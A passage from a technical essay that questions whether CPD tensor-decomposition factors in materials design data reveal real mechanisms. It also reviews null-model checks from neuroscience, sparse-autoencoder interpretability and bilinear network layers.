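| CPD | 0.99 | 0.68 | −0.33 | −0.81 | 0.25 | −0.79 |
| CPD-S | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| NeAT | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| CoSTCo | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian process | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.21 |
| CatBoost | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
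| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

With evenly sampled data, the CPD is as good as any model on the lattices, somewhat worse than the best on the barrels and worse than useless on the fibres. With biased data it does badly on all three, probably because a CPD treats the values of a variable as unrelated labels. It does not use the fact that 4 mm lies between 3 and 5 mm, so a value with few measurements gets a poorly determined entry. The smoothness constraint in CPD-S supplies some of that information, and CPD-S does much better than the CPD on all three biased data sets.

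In their abstract, Pakala and colleagues claim both interpretable factors and better generalisation from biased data, but no single model has both advantages. CoSTCo generalises best on the lattices and fibres, but the factors they interpret come from the plain CPD, which has the lowest $R^2$ of all ten models on the biased lattice and fibre data.

CoSTCo's advantage is also modest. Its $R^2$ on the biased lattice data is 0.05 higher than the Gaussian process's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (t-test, p = 0.18). It significantly outperformed the three tree-based methods. On the barrels, the best tensor model was significantly worse than all four standard methods.

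### Too many parameters, or too many solutions

Before interpreting a factor, it is worth checking whether there are enough data to determine it. A lattice component has 5 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16 entries. Because the factors can be rescaled against one another, four of these entries are redundant and 12 are free. In general, a CPD with $R$ components and $M$ modes of sizes $n_1,\dots,n_M$ has

$$R\,(n_1+\dots+n_M-M+1)$$

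free parameters.

The three-component lattice model has 36 free parameters. Pakala and colleagues plotted its factors from a fit to a quarter of the values, at most 68, which is still more than the number of parameters. The four-component barrel model has 96 free parameters and was fitted to 480 measurements. The three-component fibre model has 303 free parameters but was fitted to at most 288 measurements, so if any set of factors fits those data perfectly, infinitely many generally will.

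With 24 components, the lattice model also has more free parameters (288) than its table has cells (270). It still predicted held-out designs well, so a model can predict well even when the data can't determine its factors.

Enough measurements don't guarantee stable factors. Pakala and colleagues measured stability by fitting ten models at a time and comparing every pair with the factor match score (FMS).

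| Data set | New training data, same start | Same training data, new start | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Barrels | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Fibres | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On all three data sets, changing the random starting point altered the factors more than changing the training data did. The change in data was small, since two random 80% samples share most of their measurements. But if the data determined the factors and the fit found them, the starting point would not matter. The high scores in the first column may partly reflect the shared starting point, because gradient descent tends to leave a factor near its starting value when the data don't constrain it.

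These scores are easier to interpret as similarities between individual curves. If every matched pair of curves were equally similar, an FMS of 0.83 over five modes would mean a cosine of about 0.96 for each pair. The barrels' 0.66 over four modes would mean about 0.90, and the fibres' 0.42 over five about 0.84. Long, unrelated lists of positive numbers have a cosine of about 0.75, so the similarity between the fibre factors is not far above chance.

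Even with an average FMS of 0.83, the lattice's length factor could rise in one run and be flat in the next. The length factors have only three entries, too few for cosine similarity to clearly distinguish a profile that doubles from a flat one. Plotting the same factor from all ten runs would show whether the trend recurs.

Pakala and colleagues also compared CPD factors from evenly sampled data with factors from biased data. The FMS was 0.72 for the lattices, 0.65 for the barrels and 0.38 for the fibres. They considered the first two high enough to conclude that a CPD gives interpretable factors even from biased samples. But the CPD's $R^2$ on the biased lattice data was −0.81. The two results may come from models with different numbers of components, but they suggest that relying on a fairly high FMS could lead someone to interpret a model that predicts very badly.

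### A factor can simply repeat the raw averages

In the worked example at the beginning, the first step of the fit gave the radius factor (7, 14), which was just the average toughness at each radius. Something similar is true of every least-squares CPD. Take one component with factors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a table with no gaps. Given $a$ and $b$, the best value for entry $k$ of $c$ is

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,x_{ijk}}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2},\qquad w_{ij}=a_ib_j.$$

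The denominator is the same for every $k$, so it affects only the scale. If the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive, the factor's value at each setting $k$ is a weighted average of the data at that setting, with the same weights for every $k$. Gradient descent leads to the same formula, because at a minimum of the squared error each factor must be the best one given the others.

If the outcome increases with $k$ for every combination of the other variables, the factor must increase too, whatever the weights are. If the outcome increases only on average, the factor will usually still increase unless the weights are very uneven. An analyst who sees the factor rise could then have learned the same thing from a bar chart of averages, without any decomposition.

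With several components, each entry is still a fixed weighted sum of the data at that setting, but some weights can be negative, so one component's curve can fall while the data rise. If the table has gaps, the weights also depend on which designs were tested at each setting, so the shape of a factor can partly reflect the choice of experiments.

A more robust way to read a fitted CPD is to average its predictions at each setting of one variable. The averages combine all the components with their proper weights, so two runs with different factors but the same predictions would give the same curve.

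Unlike averages, a CPD also describes how the variables interact. For instance, it might show that extra length helps one cell geometry far more than another. Evidence for a rediscovery would be much stronger if it concerned interactions like this, the exact shape of a curve, or the number of components.

### Lattices: a real trend that was already visible

The lattice claim is about the unit cell's length in the z direction, the direction of the simulated load. Pakala and colleagues fitted three components to stiffness per gram and saw "a distinct increase in component magnitude" as the z length grew, but no clear trend with the x length. They plotted the actual data next to both factors and found the same pattern.

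They also point out that the original study of these lattices had found the z trend by another method. Gongora, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the design of lattice structures using machine learning*, trained a Gaussian process on the simulations and interpreted it with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which splits the difference between each prediction and the average prediction into contributions from the input variables. The z length had the largest average contribution to both stiffness and stiffness per gram in all five geometries. Longer cells raised the predicted stiffness.

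The two methods agree, but both models learned from the same table of 270 simulations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the table contains a strong trend, any model that fits the table accurately will show it.

The trend is strong enough to see without a model. For one series of Schwarz cells, Gongora and colleagues report stiffnesses of 156, 293 and 358 megapascals at z lengths of 3, 4 and 5 mm, a 2.3-fold increase. The fraction of the cylinder filled with plastic fell from 0.35 to 0.29 over the same range. Since mass is proportional to that fraction, stiffness per gram must have risen about 2.8-fold.

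Pakala and colleagues obtained the factor from a quarter of the data and checked it against the whole table, so the trend also held for designs the model had not seen. But a quarter of the data also includes about 22 designs for each z length. Stiffness per gram has a mean of 460 MPa/g and a standard deviation of 231 MPa/g across the table, so the raw average for each length would have a standard error of about 50 MPa/g. A trend anywhere near as large as the Schwarz one would show up clearly in three such averages.

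The z length has only three values, which also limits how impressive a rising curve can be. Three unequal numbers can be arranged in six orders, one of which rises throughout. If every order were equally likely, a given component would have a rising z factor with probability 1/6. The probability that at least one of three independent components does is

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^3=\tfrac{91}{216}\approx 42\%,$$

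and the probability that all three do is 1/216, or about 0.5%.

Pakala and colleagues mention only a "distinct increase" in the text and the caption, and don't say how many of the three components rise. If only one does, chance would produce the pattern almost half the time. If all three do, chance is an unlikely explanation, although the weighted-average argument still applies. At least they did not pick the z direction from many candidates after the fact, because the 2024 study had already singled it out.

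Two stricter tests were possible with the same data. SHAP had shown that the z length affects the predicted stiffness most in the Lidinoid geometry, so a CPD of stiffness should give Lidinoid a particularly steep dependence on z once its components are added up. The second test uses symmetry. Gongora and colleagues note that the x and y lengths have similar influence, perhaps because the cylinder is symmetric. If swapping the two lengths leaves the stiffness unchanged, it must also leave a unique CPD unchanged. Each component would then either have the same curve for x and y or have a partner with the two curves exchanged, a pattern that random factors would almost never show.

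The lattice factors are readable and, when read together, faithful to the model they come from. That model is accurate when its training data are evenly sampled. The fit reproduced a known trend that holds in the simulations, but the factors did not identify the mechanism behind it. Stretching a cell along the load probably aligns its walls better with the load, so that they bend less, but neither study tests this explanation.

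### Crossed barrels: an explanation that could fit either way

Pakala and colleagues found no clear trend in any single barrel variable. They note that a one-component model would have been easier to interpret but less accurate, so they searched the factors of a four-component model for groups of designs. One component had high values at large twist angles and small radii, and designs with this combination included some of the toughest in the actual data. They present this as the rediscovery of a real physical effect.

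The paper's physical explanation is that twisted struts turn a straight push into a mixture of bending, torsion and compression, which gives the structure more ways to absorb energy. Wide hollow struts resist bending better, which should help, but they tend to be brittle and break under compression, while narrow ones fail more gradually. The effect has limits in the paper's account, since the most extreme designs become too stiff or shatter.

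This explanation is mechanically plausible, but it came after the result. If the component had favoured large radii instead, their greater resistance to bending would have been the obvious reason, so the observed pattern gives little support to the part of the explanation about radius.

The brittleness explanation could be tested directly with existing records. The barrel data come from *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020). Their robot tested three copies of each of the 600 designs, and they classed the responses as brittle, ductile or "too strong". If wide struts lose toughness because they are brittle, wide-strut designs should have a larger share of brittle failures, especially when the other variables are held fixed.

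The "too strong" category is a reason to be careful about claiming that the factors rediscovered physics. The tests stopped when the force reached about 4.8 kilonewtons, because a part such as a car's crumple zone must not transmit too much force. Toughness is the area under the force-displacement curve, so a barrel that barely deforms before the limit gets a low score even if it could have absorbed far more energy. The stopping rule therefore accounts for part of the apparent drop in toughness among the stiffest designs. How far a barrel deforms before reaching the limit also depends on all four variables jointly, so there is no reason to expect a product of one-variable curves to represent the effect well.

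In the original study, a Gaussian process fitted to all 1,800 tests also showed several regions of high toughness rather than a single cluster. Its highest prediction was at a twist of 85° and a radius of 2.45 mm. Later experiments, in which an algorithm chose each design using the earlier results, found the toughest barrel at 131° and 1.95 mm. The description "high twist, low radius" fits the second design better than the first, which has much less twist and a radius about a quarter larger. The two designs also differ in wall thickness (0.7 mm against 1.4 mm), which the two plotted factors leave out.

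The CPD's errors are too large to be explained by inconsistent printing. When Gongora and colleagues printed one design 240 times, the toughness had a standard deviation of 12.8% of its mean. Averaging three copies should reduce that to about 7%, or roughly 1 joule for a barrel of average toughness. The CPD's root-mean-square error was 14% of the range of outcomes, or around 7 joules if the averaged results span nearly the same range as the individual tests (0.3 to 51.5 joules). The CPD therefore misses some of the structure in these data, although even the best of the ten models, CatBoost, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.76.

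The selected component is readable, and a designer could reasonably use it as a hint about where to test next. But it is only one of four components, so it doesn't faithfully describe the model by itself. With an FMS of 0.66 between runs, another random start might not produce the same component. A check against the measurements confirmed that the highlighted designs are associated with high toughness, but whether the proposed mechanisms cause that toughness remains untested.

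### Electrospun fibres: factors of a model that doesn't predict

Pakala and colleagues claim much less for the fibres, writing that it is "hard to identify any useful or physically-grounded trends" in this data set. They use the factors to show how the model treats each variable. They report that the effect of concentration varies widely from one value to the next and that some polymers tend to produce thicker fibres. Both patterns also appear in the raw data plotted alongside.

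The concentration curve may be erratic because some concentrations have too few measurements. The model estimates three numbers for each of 35 concentrations, one per component, from an average of about eight measurements per concentration. One or two measurements cannot determine three numbers, so where a concentration has only that many, the curve depends partly on the random starting values.

The tensor's data come from *Cogni-e-SpinDB 1.0* (Mahdian, Stummer and colleagues, 2026), which compiles 809 records from 57 publications that used different solvents, needles, collectors, temperatures and humidities. The tensor's five modes include none of these variables, so two experiments in the same cell can differ in ways that affect the diameter. Some publications also reported concentration by weight and others by weight per volume, so solutions with the same listed value may have different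 concentrations.

This makes even the polymer factor ambiguous. With about 96 measurements per polymer on average, the data can probably show which polymer had the thickest fibres in these publications. But if laboratories that work with one polymer also tend to use a particular solvent or needle, the factor will include the effects of those choices and may not describe the polymers themselves.

Other methods had trouble with these data too, though less than the CPD. Mahdian and colleagues fitted CatBoost to one polymer at a time and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.70 for one and 0.43 for another. In the 2026 comparison, on the three polymers together, CatBoost reached 0.55 and the CPD −0.33. But the CPD had the lowest average percentage error of the ten models, at 49%. Combined with its negative $R^2$, this suggests that its largest errors were on the thickest fibres.

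Pakala and colleagues similarly take the low FMS and the poor predictions as signs that the fibre data have a weaker low-rank structure. They list the low-rank assumption, the small data sets and the fixed grids of design values among the study's limitations. Most of the evidence against reading much into these factors comes from their own tests.

The factors are faithful to the fitted model in the narrow sense that they are its parameters. But the model predicts new fibres worse than a constant would, so this is no reason to believe that the curves are true. A fairer test would use experiments with a single polymer and solvent, where a more concentrated solution is usually more viscous and gives thicker fibres. The concentration factor should then rise steadily with concentration for every random start of the fit.

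## Can convincing factor patterns appear without a mechanism behind them?

A curve that looks physical may come from the fitting method or from some simple property of the data. To check, an analyst can repeat the analysis on a null model, meaning artificial data or an untrained model that lacks the claimed structure. If the curve appears there too, finding it in the real data is not evidence for the claim. Most of the documented cases come from neuroscience and AI research and involve methods related to the CPD rather than the CPD itself, so we have to work out how far each one applies to the CPD.

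### Smooth noise produces waves

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find patterns in a matrix. It finds the profile that accounts for the most variance, then the perpendicular profile that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. When applied to recordings over time, PCA often returns waves that look like oscillations in whatever produced the recordings. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that such waves can appear when nothing oscillates. Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), explains that the waves can arise simply because the signals are smooth, or because the same brief signal occurs at different times.

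A small example shows where the waves come from. Suppose each recording has five values, and each value is the sum of two successive random numbers, so that neighbouring values share one number. If the random numbers have variance 1, every value has variance 2, neighbours have covariance 1, and all other pairs have covariance 0. PCA looks for the eigenvectors of this covariance matrix. Multiplying a profile $v$ by the matrix replaces each entry $v_t$ with $v_{t-1}+2v_t+v_{t+1}$. For a sine wave,

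$$\sin(\theta-\delta)+2\sin\theta+\sin(\theta+\delta)=(2+2\cos\delta)\sin\theta,$$

so the result is the same wave, only larger. Sine waves that reach zero just outside the recording are therefore the eigenvectors, and the slowest waves have the most variance. The first two are (0.50, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87), which account for 37% and 30% of the variance. Plotted against each other they trace a neat arc, although the data are noise.

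With only three values per recording, the first two profiles are (0.71, 1, 0.71) and (1, 0, −1). The second is a straight line and accounts for a third of the variance. The lattice designs had three cell lengths in each direction, so smooth noise can easily produce a steady rise across them.

Signals that shift in time have the same effect. If a brief pulse can occur at any moment, nearby moments tend to be active together, and the covariance again depends mainly on the gap between them. Dyer and Kording note that PCA of smooth images also gives wave patterns. Very different data sets can therefore have similar principal components, which makes it hard to trace a component to a particular cause.

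All of this concerns matrices, and extending it to the CPD is an inference. In a complete table, a CPD's factors are weighted sums of the data, so smooth data will generally give smooth factors, whatever process produced the data. It is less certain that the factors would also look like waves, because PCA's later waves depend on profiles being perpendicular, which a CPD doesn't require. An analyst can test this for a particular table by fitting the same CPD to smooth noise of the same dimensions.

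### Surrogates that keep the simpler statistics

Smooth noise is a crude null model because real data have simple properties besides smoothness. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham introduced a more refined one, tensor maximum entropy. It generates artificial data sets that share the real data's means and covariances along each mode but are otherwise as random as possible.

For a tensor of neurons, times and experimental conditions, the method works as follows:

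1. Compute the means and three covariance matrices, which describe how similarly any two neurons, any two moments and any two conditions behave.
2. Among all probability distributions with these means and covariances, find the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least additional structure.
3. Draw many artificial tensors from that distribution, analyse each like the real one, and count how often the result is as strong.

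The distribution in step 2 is a normal distribution with a simple form. After subtracting the means, rewrite the tensor using the eigenvectors of the three covariance matrices as axes. Each entry $z_{ijk}$ of the rewritten tensor is then independent noise with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(z_{ijk})=\frac{1}{\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_k},$$

where the numbers $\alpha_i$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$ are chosen to reproduce the three covariance matrices. The surrogates are as smooth in time as the real data, and their neurons are as alike. But they contain no systematic arrangement across modes, such as one group of neurons following another by a fixed delay in every condition.

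Neuroscientists have used these surrogates to check claims about motor cortex, which helps control movement. If we treat the activity of all recorded neurons at one moment as a point, the point moves as the animal reaches for something. In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that this point tends to rotate. To measure the rotation, researchers reduce the activity $x$ to about six dimensions with PCA and fit $\dot{x}=Mx$, with $M$ restricted to matrices that produce only rotation. Dyer and Kording mention later work in which this method found rotations in data that had none.

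Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained an artificial network to hold a simulated arm steady against pushes. The rotation equation fit the network's output layer with an $R^2$ of 0.55, compared with a median of 0.27 for the surrogates (p = 0.001). Simple statistics could therefore account for about half of the apparent rotation. For 553 motor cortex neurons recorded from monkeys doing a similar task, the $R^2$ was 0.41, also significantly higher than for the surrogates.

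A weak pattern can still be significant in this test. When the network instead tracked a target moving at constant speed, the $R^2$ was only 0.13, but this was significant because the surrogates, which are tailored to each data set, rotated even less.

The test can also miss rotations when there are too few signals. Kalidindi and colleagues wanted to compare neurons with muscles and joints, which provide far fewer signals, so they sampled equally few neurons. Rotations that had been significant no longer were, because the small sample contained too little information to distinguish the neurons' unchanged behaviour from the null model. They found the test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals.

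Even a significant result does not identify the cause. Many neuroscientists had taken the rotations as evidence that connections within motor cortex generate the movement pattern. But when Kalidindi and colleagues removed the connections within each layer of their network and retrained it, its activity still rotated significantly ($R^2$ = 0.43, p = 0.02). The rotation came from sensory feedback, which rotates because a joint's velocity changes before its position does. The surrogates had ruled out an explanation based on simple statistics, but finding this rival mechanism required a second model.

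In *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021) studied how 2,343 neurons in the auditory cortex of mice respond when a sound stops. Their null model was a rival mechanism in which neurons don't interact and each has its own fixed time course, which different sounds only scale up or down. This model reproduced the main features of the response to any single sound, including its small number of dimensions. It failed on the 16 sounds together because the real responses to different sounds lay mostly in perpendicular directions. A model with interactions reproduced those perpendicular responses too. The patterns in the response to one sound, however suggestive, were therefore not evidence that the neurons interact.

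### One pattern split into many components

A CPD can also split one pattern into many tidy components, because each component must be a product of one-variable profiles. Suppose ten neurons fire one after another on every trial, and the whole sequence is stronger on some trials than on others. A table of these neurons against time has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is ten. A CPD therefore needs ten components for this one sequence, just as it needs extra components for a non-separable law. All ten have the same trial factor, so they aren't unique.

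Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, developed a method for such data, called sliceTCA. Each of its components combines one profile with a whole matrix, or slice, instead of with two further profiles:

$$x_{ntk}\approx\sum_r u^{(r)}_nA^{(r)}_{tk}+\sum_r v^{(r)}_tB^{(r)}_{nk}+\sum_r w^{(r)}_kC^{(r)}_{nt},$$

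where $n$ stands for the neuron, $t$ for the time and $k$ for the trial. The firing sequence is one component of the last type, with the sequence itself in $C$ and its strength on each trial in $w$. A CPD component is the special case in which the slice has rank one.

Wagner and colleagues recorded 286 neurons in a mouse's cerebellum and premotor cortex while the mouse moved a handle forward and then left or right for a reward. The data covered 218 trials, with 150 time points in each. Pellegrino and colleagues selected a sliceTCA model of these data with six components, three with a profile over trials and three with a profile over neurons. One trial profile separated correct movements from errors, another separated left from right, and a third declined slowly over the session. A CPD needed 18 components to match this model's performance, and some of them were redundant. Counting each component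 as a separate process would therefore give three times as many processes with the CPD as with sliceTCA.

Comparing 6 sliceTCA components with 18 CPD components overstates sliceTCA's advantage, because slices are large. By my count, the six sliceTCA components contain 228,312 numbers and the 18 CPD components only 11,772. The CPD is more compact by that measure, so we can't determine from either component count how many processes there are.

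SliceTCA's components are not unique either, because part of one slice can move into a slice of another type without changing the fitted tensor. Pellegrino and colleagues resolve this with further criteria, such as preferring small slices and perpendicular profiles, but these are conventions rather than findings about the brain. They also tested the method on simulated neurons with two known inputs. SliceTCA recovered both inputs, while the CPD needed many more components, which shows that the CPD can split a simple mechanism into many parts. However, the simulation had exactly the form that sliceTCA assumes, so the test doesn't establish which form suits the mouse data.

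### Readable features from untrained networks

AI researchers can build a particularly clean null model by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. Several have done this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a language model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

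Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature in words and used the description to judge which words activated it, and the feature's score measured how accurate those judgements were. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred scored near chance. In smaller models, the trained versions scored higher by a clearer margin.

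A random network has learned nothing about language, so its readable features probably come from the input text. The same word enters the network in the same form each time, and random weights preserve much of that regularity. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few distinct words. Features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract meanings. Because of this difference, which the readability score did not capture, Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

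In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts that the model states (0.73 against 0.72).

The closest matches mostly came from a baseline that was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Baselines with completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the trained version. The standard scores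 are therefore too lenient, but training does improve the fit.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, even though they fit the activations reasonably well.

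*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds that in a language model with random weights, some patterns of activity correlate with whether a film review is positive. Its title refers to a 2009 study with a similar result, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had compared many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance.

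Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove that example. A more fundamental problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, in which case better statistics alone are not enough to choose between them. The paper recommends testing explanations against random alternatives and reporting every explanation that fits rather than an arbitrary one.

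Not all of this applies to tensor factors. A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so some will match a concept by luck, while the CPDs of design data had between 3 and 24 components. A CPD can also be unique, which removes one source of incompatible explanations. But an analyst who searches through enough patterns can still find a match by luck. The barrel model has four components and four design variables. The variables form six pairs, which gives six plots per component, or 24 in total. If each plot had a 5% chance of matching a plausible mechanism by luck, and the plots were independent, the chance of at least one match would be $1-0.95^{24}$, or about 71%.

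The results also show that readability proves little unless it has also been measured on a null model. An expert who recognises a curve is also judging its readability, and that judgement means little unless curves from data without the mechanism are harder to recognise.

### Null models for a table of measurements

For a table of designs and measured outcomes, an analyst can choose between null models that keep different amounts of the real data.

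| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outcomes | the measured values and the list of tested designs | every link between design and outcome |
| Shuffled residuals | the average effect of each variable, approximately | interactions between variables |
| Maximum entropy surrogates | the means and covariances along each mode | any further coordination between modes |

Shuffling the outcomes assigns the measured values to the tested designs at random. Beating this null model may show only that the design affects the outcome somehow. The result also depends on what the analyst compares. In the invented eight-design table, the twisted designs have an average toughness of 15 and the straight ones 6. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight values into two groups of four, 6 give the "twisted" group an average of at least 15. A difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of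 the time, even though the table follows an exact law. The product form arises by chance much less often. Of the 40,320 ways to order the eight values, only 48, or about 0.1%, fit a single component exactly, and all of these are the original table with its variables or settings relabelled.

Shuffled residuals are a stricter comparison for claims about interactions. The analyst first predicts each outcome by adding up the average effects of the variables. For the large, thick, twisted design, the prediction is 23.75 and the true value is 30, so the residual is 6.25. The analyst then shuffles the residuals among the designs and adds them back to the predictions, which assigns that 6.25 to a random design. The average effect of twisting stays roughly the same, but any extra benefit from combining the high settings disappears.

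If CPDs of the shuffled lattice data also had factors that rise with cell length, the rise would reflect only the averages, as the weighted-average argument predicts. For the barrels, the claim concerned a combination of high twist and small radius. The analyst could therefore refit the four-component model to many shuffled tables and count how often the best-looking combination, out of all the plots, is at least as tough as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such tests need few repetitions. With 20 artificial data sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05.

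The result depends on what the analyst counts as an average effect. If the effects multiply and the analyst takes logarithms first, the average effects explain the eight-design table perfectly, leaving no residuals to shuffle, so the null model reproduces the real table. Shuffling also assumes that the residuals are interchangeable, which is false if tough designs vary more than weak ones.

Maximum entropy surrogates are harder to use here. Half of the barrel table is empty, so the analyst would have to estimate the covariances from incomplete data. Its longest mode has only 11 values, and Kalidindi and colleagues found the test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals. The surrogates also preserve some of the structure the analyst wants to test. If all the variation across radii follows a single curve in the real data, it follows the same curve in every surrogate, so the surrogates are better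 for testing how profiles combine than for testing the shape of one profile.

### When a null model reproduces a real pattern

A null model does not refute a factor. Twisting multiplies toughness by 2.5 in the eight-design table, although shuffled outcomes match the difference in averages 9% of the time. The random language models' features also correspond to real words. Such patterns may be real, but finding them with this method is not evidence that they have the claimed cause.

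The reply is a good reason to look for other evidence, which sometimes already exists. In the lattice simulations, one series of designs differs only in cell length, and stiffness per gram rises with that length. A null model that kept the average effects would probably also produce a factor that rises with cell length, but the trend would still be real because the simulations establish it.

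## Do tensor factors show what a trained neural network has learned?

Researchers can test whether factors are faithful more easily in a neural network than in a brain or a water sample, because they can inspect every weight, remove any part and run the network again. In a few designs the weights already form a low-rank tensor, so the factors describe the computation exactly. Most networks don't have this form, so anyone who decomposes one after training has to show that the network uses those components in its computation.

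### A layer that is already a CPD

In an ordinary network layer, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. These functions make the layer hard to describe algebraically. In a bilinear layer, each hidden neuron instead multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so the layer computes $(Wx)\odot(Vx)$, where $x$ is the input, $W$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

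If $p_{kh}$ is the weight of hidden neuron $h$ in output $k$, then that output is

$$y_k=\sum_h p_{kh}\Big(\sum_i w_{hi}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{hj}x_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_h p_{kh}\,w_{hi}\,v_{hj}\Big)x_ix_j.$$

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that the last bracket is a three-mode tensor in CPD form. It has one component per hidden neuron, whose factors are the neuron's outgoing weights and its two sets of incoming weights. These weights are already learned in training, so there is no need to fit a decomposition.

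These factors aren't always the best ones to interpret. Take a layer with two inputs, one output and a single hidden neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and (4, 2). It computes

$$(x_1+2x_2)(4x_1+2x_2)=4x_1^2+10x_1x_2+4x_2^2.$$

Its weight tensor has the entries 4 and 2 in the first row and 8 and 4 in the second. Because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number, the 2 and the 8 affect the output only through their sum, 10. We can therefore replace each with 5, which gives the matrix $M$ from the discussion of uniqueness, with rows (4, 5) and (5, 4). All layers with this symmetric version compute the same function, even if their weights differ.

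Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore decompose the symmetric version, and they do so for one output direction at a time. The direction might be the one that raises the network's score for the digit 5. Adding up the tensor's slices with the weights of that direction leaves a symmetric matrix $Q$. If $Q$ has eigenvectors $q_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the output in that direction is

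$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern, and the output depends only on how strongly the input matches each one, with no interactions between patterns. Keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude gives the best low-rank approximation of $Q$. A few eigenvectors may be enough to explain one output, even in a layer with thousands of hidden neurons.

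The disadvantage is that choosing one output direction removes a mode, leaving a matrix whose factors are ambiguous. Requiring perpendicular eigenvectors settles the ambiguity by convention. For the small layer, the eigenvectors give $4.5(x_1+x_2)^2-0.5(x_1-x_2)^2$, a large square minus a small one, which is exactly equal to the product of two sums that the layer computes.

### Digits and clothing

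Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then displayed the eigenvectors as images. A digit's top eigenvector usually resembles a typical example of the digit or one of its strokes. For clothing, the eigenvectors highlight edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

Those readings are judgements by eye, but other results were measured. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by just 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. This similarity is better evidence than it would be for positive factors, because unrelated eigenvectors would have a cosine near zero.

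Another network was trained on a known rule from a public interpretability challenge. It had to answer "true" if an image closely matched a particular handwritten 1 or the same image with black and white swapped. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target 1. One eigenvector covers both versions of the image because squaring the match removes its sign. The test favoured the method because the rule has almost exactly the form that a bilinear layer computes. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which has a different design.

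Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions by making masks from those for the digit 3 and adding the masks to images of other digits. The masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with shuffled pixels did, and the network labelled more of the images as 3.

A similar test shows that a factor can accurately describe what a network computes without describing the world correctly. When the researchers trained a network without adding noise to the images, some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the border, where digits rarely appear. Masks restricted to that border still fooled the network, so it was using those pixels, even though they reflect accidents of the training images rather than the shapes of digits.

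### Two eigenvectors for one multiplication

The outputs of a middle layer in a language model have no obvious meanings, so it is harder to choose a direction to explain. Pearce and colleagues took their input and output features from sparse autoencoders. Their main example, which they describe as cherry-picked, comes from a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. One output feature makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation such as "not". It needs two kinds of input feature at once, one that signals a negation and one that favours negative words such as "bad".

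This output feature has two eigenvalues far from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. A little algebra explains the pair. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two inputs, then

$$ab=\tfrac14(a+b)^2-\tfrac14(a-b)^2.$$

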